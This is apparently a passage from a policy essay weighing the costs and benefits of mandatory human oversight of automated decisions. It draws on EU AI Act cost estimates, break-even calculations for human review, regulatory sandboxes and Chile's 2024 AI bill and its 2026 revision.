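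Green objects that the wrong person is usually held responsible. In his example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. They had done poor work, but they had not chosen to equip the police force with this software.

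The objection is a good reason to hold more people responsible, including those with more power, but it doesn't make the official on the case unnecessary. A clerk can reasonably answer for whether she read the file, while her managers should answer for how many files she had, how accurate the software was and whether anyone had tested her ability to correct it. Only the managers can compare the two error rates and decide whether a review is worth having.

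A legislature may still want a human decision for its own sake, in criminal sentencing for example, even where the software makes fewer mistakes. It should then admit that some people will get a wrong decision because of that choice. With the system that has a 1% error rate, that would be 69 more people in every 10,000.

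## Where human oversight conflicts with innovation

If a legislature insists on a human decision, somebody has to pay the human, and everyone else has to wait for her. Companies and some governments argue that this keeps useful AI off the market. The argument has four premises:

1. Human oversight adds a cost to each AI system or each decision.
2. For some useful systems, this cost exceeds the gain from using them.
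3. Companies therefore don't build or adopt those systems.
4. Oversight brings no gain in trust or avoided harm that makes up for the loss.

### What oversight costs per system

In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, and two consultancies estimated the costs of the planned AI Act. They calculated what a company would spend to meet each group of requirements for high-risk systems, using a typical AI system that costs 170,000 euros to develop.

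| Requirement | Estimated cost per system, in euros |
|---|---|
| Training data | 2,763 |
| Documentation and records | 4,390 |
| Information for users | 3,627 |
| Human oversight | 7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 10,733 |
| Total | 29,277 |

Human oversight makes up more than a quarter of the total compliance cost and almost 5% of the development cost. In its proposal for the Act, the Commission used a lower total of 6,000 to 7,000 euros per system for providers, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for checking compliance. It counted the overseers' time separately, at 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year for each user of a system.

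The Commission's range of 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year is enough for occasional review but far too low for constant review. If staff time costs 40 euros an hour, it pays for 125 to 200 hours. The supermarket chain could read all 900 applications for its warehouse jobs two to four times a year, since each round takes 45 hours. The bank clerk who checks 200 loan applications every working day costs about 64,000 euros a year.

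The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, thought the burden was much larger. It estimated in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. A company with a turnover of 10 million euros could pay up to 400,000 euros to deploy one high-risk system. Most of that sum was for a quality management system, the internal procedures that the Act requires of providers. CEPS had expected setting one up to cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros.

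CEPS researchers replied that the critics had applied the cost of high-risk systems to all spending on AI, although CEPS expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. Also, only a company that did none of this work already would pay the full 29,277 euros. Medical device manufacturers, for example, have had quality management systems for years.

The reply refutes the 31 billion euro figure, but CEPS may have underestimated how many systems the rules would cover. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in companies against the draft law. It found that 18% were high-risk and could not tell whether another 40% were.

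All these figures are forecasts, because the duties don't apply yet. AI now writes much of the code at some software companies. This has probably made an override function cheaper to build than it was in 2021, but an hour of a human reviewer's time has not become cheaper in the same way.

### How many minutes of review a system can bear

Suppose a reviewer costs 40 euros an hour, the system gains *g* euros per decision before review costs, and staff review a share *r* of decisions. By this rough calculation, review costs more than the system gains when each review takes longer than 60 × *g* ÷ (40 × *r*) minutes.

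The gains in the table are invented but plausible. Software that replaces twenty minutes of work on a loan application saves about 13 euros, or 12 after the cost of the software. Using software to screen a CV that a recruiter would read in three minutes saves much less, and a fraud check on a card payment gains only a few cents on average.

| Use | Gain per decision | Break-even if staff review everything | What staff review instead | Break-even then |
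|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | 12 euros | 18 minutes | Refusals, 1 in 4 | 72 minutes |
| CV | 1.80 euros | 2.7 minutes | Doubtful cases, 1 in 10 | 27 minutes |
| Card payment | 4 cents | 3.6 seconds | Disputed blocks, 1 in 1,000 | 60 minutes |

Nobody can assess a card payment in 3.6 seconds, so a duty to review each one would end automatic fraud checks. Spending three minutes on each CV would cost more than the ranking software saves. The bank, by contrast, could give its clerk 18 minutes for each file and still break even, so if it gives her only two, it does so to keep nearly all of the gain.

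The burden of oversight can therefore outweigh the benefits of a useful system, mainly when people have to check every one of a large number of low-stakes decisions. But few laws require this. The EU's AI Act requires only that a person can override a high-risk system, and Canada requires a human to make every decision only when government decisions have serious effects.

The calculation so far leaves out the harm that review prevents. Whether review is worth its cost depends heavily on which decisions the reviewers check. In the earlier example of a system that gets 5% of 10,000 decisions wrong, reviewers who checked everything reduced errors by 55. At five minutes per decision, this costs about 33,000 euros, or 600 euros for each error removed. Reviewers who checked only the 2,000 refusals removed 104 errors for about 6,700 euros, or 64 euros each. A wrongly refused loan or housing benefit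 easily does 64 euros of damage.

### Lost speed

Oversight can also delay work. Suppose the housing office starts an AI agent on a six-hour task at six in the evening. At eight, the agent reaches a step that needs approval and waits for an official who arrives at nine the next morning. The agent finishes at one in the afternoon instead of midnight.

The office can recover much of this time if the official approves only the finished letters, which the agent can draft by midnight. This works when the dangerous step comes last, but not when the agent has to take that step before it can continue, for example when it must pay for records that the rest of its work depends on.

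People and software can sometimes work at the same time. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a program that searches brain scans for signs of a stroke and immediately alerts a specialist, who gets involved sooner, while a radiologist reads the scan as usual. If the manufacturer had designed the program to wait for the radiologist's approval before sending the alert, the oversight would have delayed treatment without protecting anyone.

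A slower release is harder to avoid. A provider that updates its ranking software every week cannot run a two-week test of recruiters on each version. It could limit the test to updates that change the screen or the kind of mistakes the software makes, but it may not know in advance which updates change the mistakes. Speed and oversight do conflict here, and a provider that skips the tests to release faster transfers the risk to applicants.

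### Open wording

The AI Act and Chile's 2024 bill both require oversight in proportion to the risks. This lowers the cost for harmless systems, since a company doesn't have to supervise a spam filter as closely as a credit-scoring system. But it also makes the duty harder to predict. A company willing to pay for oversight may still not know how much is enough, because a regulator may judge the risk differently.

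Amunátegui and colleagues think this kind of uncertainty would discourage investment in Chile. The bill's transitional articles support them on one point. In the text from the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, the law takes effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, but the science ministry has twelve months from publication to list the high-risk systems. If the law had been published in November, companies would have had to follow the principles from January, but might not have learned until the following November whether the stricter rules covered them.

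Research on medical devices suggests that regulatory uncertainty can delay new products. Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek US approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about 34% longer than later applicants, a difference of roughly seven months. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but the wait became shorter once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Device approval is stricter than any procedure in the Chilean bill, so the finding about delay doesn't apply there. The finding about guidelines probably does, and it is an argument against deleting the oversight duty. If companies suffer because "appropriately controlled" is vague, officials can publish examples of arrangements that comply.

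### Small firms and systems that nobody builds

Building and testing an override costs about the same whether a provider has many customers or few. To recover 7,764 euros spent on oversight, a provider must add about eight euros to each customer's bill if it sells to 1,000 employers, and about 776 euros if it sells to ten. Reviewers' time depends more on the number of cases, so a clinic with 200 patients needs far fewer hours than a hospital with 20,000. The main burden of oversight on small providers therefore comes from design, testing and paperwork.

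EU legislators tried to reduce this burden. Under the AI Act, the smallest companies may use a simplified quality management system, and small and medium-sized firms face lower maximum fines than large ones. But relief that ends at a fixed size can discourage firms from growing or innovating. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied firms in France, where many extra labour rules start at 50 employees. Firms just below that threshold were less likely to innovate when demand grew, and the economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by more than 5%. A Chilean firm close to the sales limit for lighter standards could have a similar reason to stay small.

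The best-known evidence that European rules keep products off the market concerns the GDPR. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the regulation took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. This supports the premise that companies respond to costs by building less. But it is weak evidence about oversight, because the right to human intervention is a small part of the GDPR and most apps make no decisions to which that right applies. The study also measured what users lost when apps disappeared, but not the value of the privacy they gained.

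In the EU's official surveys, firms that considered AI but did not adopt it cite a lack of expertise more often than unclear legal consequences. Legal doubts still rank high, so removing them would help some firms.

### Trust and avoided harm

Article 1 of the EU AI Act lists the uptake of trustworthy AI and support for innovation among the law's purposes. Defenders of the Act argue that the two go together because people use systems they trust.

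An experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) suggests that people who work with AI are more willing to use it when they can correct it. Participants were paid to predict students' test results and could choose to rely on a statistical model that made visible mistakes. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. About three quarters chose it when they could adjust each prediction slightly, and their predictions became more accurate as a result. Bank staff may likewise use a score more if they can correct it within limits.

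The public's behaviour gives less support to the idea that adoption depends on trust. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of respondents used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Many people evidently adopt AI without trusting it, especially when it is convenient and free. A job applicant whose CV is ranked by software doesn't choose that software, so her distrust will hardly reduce the supplier's sales.

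The stronger reason to think oversight has compensating benefits is that it can prevent harm. From 2015 Australia's government used a program to compare welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax data and demand repayment. Officials had previously examined discrepancies by hand, and automation let them send about as many letters in a week as they had in a year. The program spread annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme, known as Robodebt, had cost the state about 565 million Australian dollars more than it saved. The false demands also distressed the people who received them.

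Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and its method was unlawful whether officials or a computer applied it. Officials ordered to apply it might have sent the same letters more slowly. But an official who calls an employer about one odd case can discover what is wrong with the method, and the government counted removing that work as a saving.

### Why the EU waited

The EU's legislators postponed the oversight duties together with the other requirements for high-risk systems. Their amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment would have started. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

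The Commission's main reason was that companies could not yet know how to comply. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, and several member states had not named the authorities that would supervise the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, had asked for a two-year pause. The oversight standard supports their case, since the public consultation on its draft ran until October 2026 in Germany, two months after providers would have had to meet the duty.

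The reason is good for providers but weaker for deployers. A provider wants to know how regulators will test an override before building one. The supermarket chain does not need a European standard to appoint a trained recruiter, give her authority over the shortlist and allow her enough time. Legislators could have applied the duties in Article 26 earlier to systems that already allow an override, but they postponed both articles.

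More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's plans to loosen digital rules, which included the AI amendment. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification, but in January 2026 they expressed concern about the postponement and asked legislators to keep it as short as possible. Its effects could last longer than the new dates suggest, because the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have a later deadline. If a supplier releases ranking software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, employers can use it for years without the duties in Articles 14 and 26. Most software changes too often for this exemption to last, but the postponement gives suppliers sixteen more months to release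 systems that qualify for it.

The delay lets companies pay for oversight later, and avoid paying twice if the standards differ from what they expected, but it doesn't make oversight any cheaper. A company that had trained its reviewers by the summer of 2026 gains nothing from the delay and competes for another year with companies that had not.

### Chile's two aims and its sandboxes

Chile's 2024 bill also combines the two aims. Article 1 states that the bill's purpose is to promote the "creation, development, innovation and implementation" of AI at the service of human beings, and requires AI to respect democratic principles, the rule of law and fundamental rights. The article gives neither aim priority, so if a ministry had to choose between a cheaper supervision rule and a safer one, supporters of either could cite it.

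The bill's main practical response is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test new systems for a limited time before release. Under Article 20, any public body may set one up within its own field. That body agrees a plan with the prospective provider, watches for significant risks and checks whether the provider's safeguards work. The provider must reduce any such risk immediately. If it fails to do so, the public body can suspend or end the test.

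A sandbox could provide evidence about human oversight that is otherwise hard to get. Before a hospital's ranking software goes on sale, the health ministry could have surgeons use it with a mix of correct and deliberately wrong rankings, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct rankings they wrongly change. Spain has run a similar sandbox. It admitted twelve high-risk systems in 2025, and AESIA's guides to the AI Act came out of it.

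Under Article 21, a company in the sandbox that follows the plan and the official guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines. It remains liable for "any harm" that the experiment causes to others, but the president's message describes the ordinary claim for compensation in Article 28 as based on fault. On a literal reading, a careful company could therefore owe more compensation for an accident inside the sandbox than for the same accident outside it. This protects the people a system is tested on, who may not have asked to take part, but it weakens a company's incentive to enter the sandbox.

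Companies also have less need for the sandbox because the bill already exempts research and pre-release testing that respect fundamental rights, except for tests in real conditions. A sandbox would be useful for those tests, where overseers matter most, but the bill doesn't require any public body to create one. The AI Act, by contrast, requires every EU member state to have at least one. Article 22 of the bill promises small firms priority access only to existing sandboxes, and only as far as the budget allows.

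Some evidence suggests that sandboxes help firms grow. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2020) studied the British financial regulator's sandbox and found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms that had not. Investors may have valued a firm's selection by the regulator as much as the test itself. Either way, firms that accepted supervision attracted more money, which is hard to reconcile with the view that supervision itself drives investment away.

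### The reversal of 2026

Gabriel Boric's government wrote Chile's AI bill. José Antonio Kast succeeded him as president in March 2026, and Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, set out to replace the text. Ex-Ante's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported at the end of August that she called it "incongruente" (inconsistent) and criticised it for following European legislation centred on risk prevention and prohibitions. She looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which she associated with incentives for investment and innovation.

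The US and Singaporean models both include more human oversight than the contrast suggests, the US in its rules for federal agencies and Singapore in its advice to companies. A Chilean law could borrow from either country and still keep people in control of serious decisions.

In early October, Lincolao called the choice between innovation and safety in AI "a false dilemma" and argued that the debate could not have a tone of fear, "because fear paralyses" (Gómez, 2026, *Ximena Lincolao*). She planned a flexible framework law. She also accepted that AI would increase unemployment and proposed training in response. Cooperativa quoted her as wanting to enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels", since a country that only observes is "a passenger".

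The minister's claim that safety and innovation don't conflict is true of many systems, but not all. The bank in the break-even table could afford a careful review of every refusal and stay well above break-even. A government that demanded a human check on each card payment, however, would have to choose between safety and innovation. Her claim is also hard to reconcile with the case for replacing the bill, because if the two don't conflict, a government doesn't need to give up safeguards in order to innovate. She could reply that she objects to a particular method of pursuing safety, the risk categories, which require a company to classify its system before it knows what the system will do.

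CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that the Senate's committee on science and technology stopped waiting for the government to file its amendment and unanimously approved the "idea of legislating" in early November. The committee set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments. Its members agreed that Chile should have a law on AI and sent the bill to the full Senate. They did not endorse individual articles, so the vote is not evidence that they wanted to keep the principle of human oversight.

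One cause of the delay seems to have been a disagreement within the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November that the president's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that handles relations with Congress had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the minister's draft. The finance ministry objected to "100% accelerated depreciation" for technology firms, which would let them deduct the whole cost of equipment from taxable profit at once instead of over several years. At a tax rate of 27%, a firm that bought servers for 10 million dollars would cut its first-year tax bill by 2.7 million dollars, compared with 540,000 if it deducted the cost evenly over five years. A week later, Ex-Ante's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the finance minister's team had rejected the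 benefit.

Tax breaks and lighter oversight both encourage the same companies. A finance minister will notice the cost of a tax break because it appears in the budget, but while a draft circulates, no ministry objects on behalf of the patients, tenants and job applicants who would be harmed by lighter oversight.

The government filed the substitute amendment on Friday 4 December. Lincolao told Olmos and Rivera that it "enshrines the freedom to innovate". They describe it as an enabling framework law that lets people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state, and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works are still open for debate. The 2024 bill had favoured companies more on copyright. Its Article 31 would have let them copy published works for data analysis without permission or payment, unless the copying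 was a disguised way of exploiting the works.

The freedom from prior authorisation changes less than it seems to, because the government's 2024 bill did not require permits either. Only the deputies' 2023 motion had proposed them.

Critics have focused on what the new approach leaves out. The experts whom Corvalán quoted in September worried about rights. In *Ley de IA en Chile*, Renzo Gandolfi (2026) asks which model would protect people and also let Chile develop its own AI capabilities. Gandolfi wrote in November that the debate should not be a contest between people who want to speed technology up and people who want to restrict it. El Mostrador's *Doctrina Lincolao para IA en Chile es chipe libre para hoy* (2026) is harsher, and its full headline translates roughly as "free rein today and the bill tomorrow". It describes a draft with voluntary certification and tax benefits for technology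 companies. Voluntary certification rewards companies that already supervise their systems well, but the letting agency whose chatbot rejects tenants without any override would not apply for it.

### Whether the oversight principle survives

It is too early to say whether the government kept or deleted the principle of human intervention and oversight, because the reported features of the amendment are consistent with either. A law can allow AI without prior authorisation and also require that people can control it, as the 2024 bill did. Dropping the risk categories, as the minister planned in October, would not remove the principle, because Article 4 applied to every operator whatever the risk. Leaving penalties to other laws is also inconclusive, since the 2024 bill set no fine for breaching the principle alone.

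The duty in Article 8(f), on the supervision of high-risk systems, is in greater danger. If the amendment has no high-risk category, the duty as now written would apply to nothing. If penalties come only from other laws, the fine for breaching the duty would also disappear. Chile could then keep the sentence about AI as a tool at the service of human beings but lose the only supervision rule that a regulator could have enforced with a fine.

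Other laws would make up for this more in some sectors than in others. A health authority may be able to act against a hospital whose waiting list nobody can correct. The rejected tenant would depend mainly on her right to human intervention under the delayed data protection law. An authority might also have to wait until a patient was hurt, if its sectoral law punishes harm but not running a system without an override.

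Keeping an enforceable duty need not cost much. CEPS estimates that designing a system for oversight costs several thousand euros once, whereas checking every decision costs money for as long as the system runs. Senators who share the minister's concern for innovation could require a human override for decisions that seriously affect someone's rights, and let each company choose how often its staff review cases, provided it can justify its choice. The duty would then still cover the waiting list but not the card payments.

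The Chamber of Deputies passed its version of the bill in October 2025, including a requirement that people can control AI systems. Any changes the Senate makes have to go back to the Chamber, so deputies who voted for that requirement would have to vote again before it could be removed.
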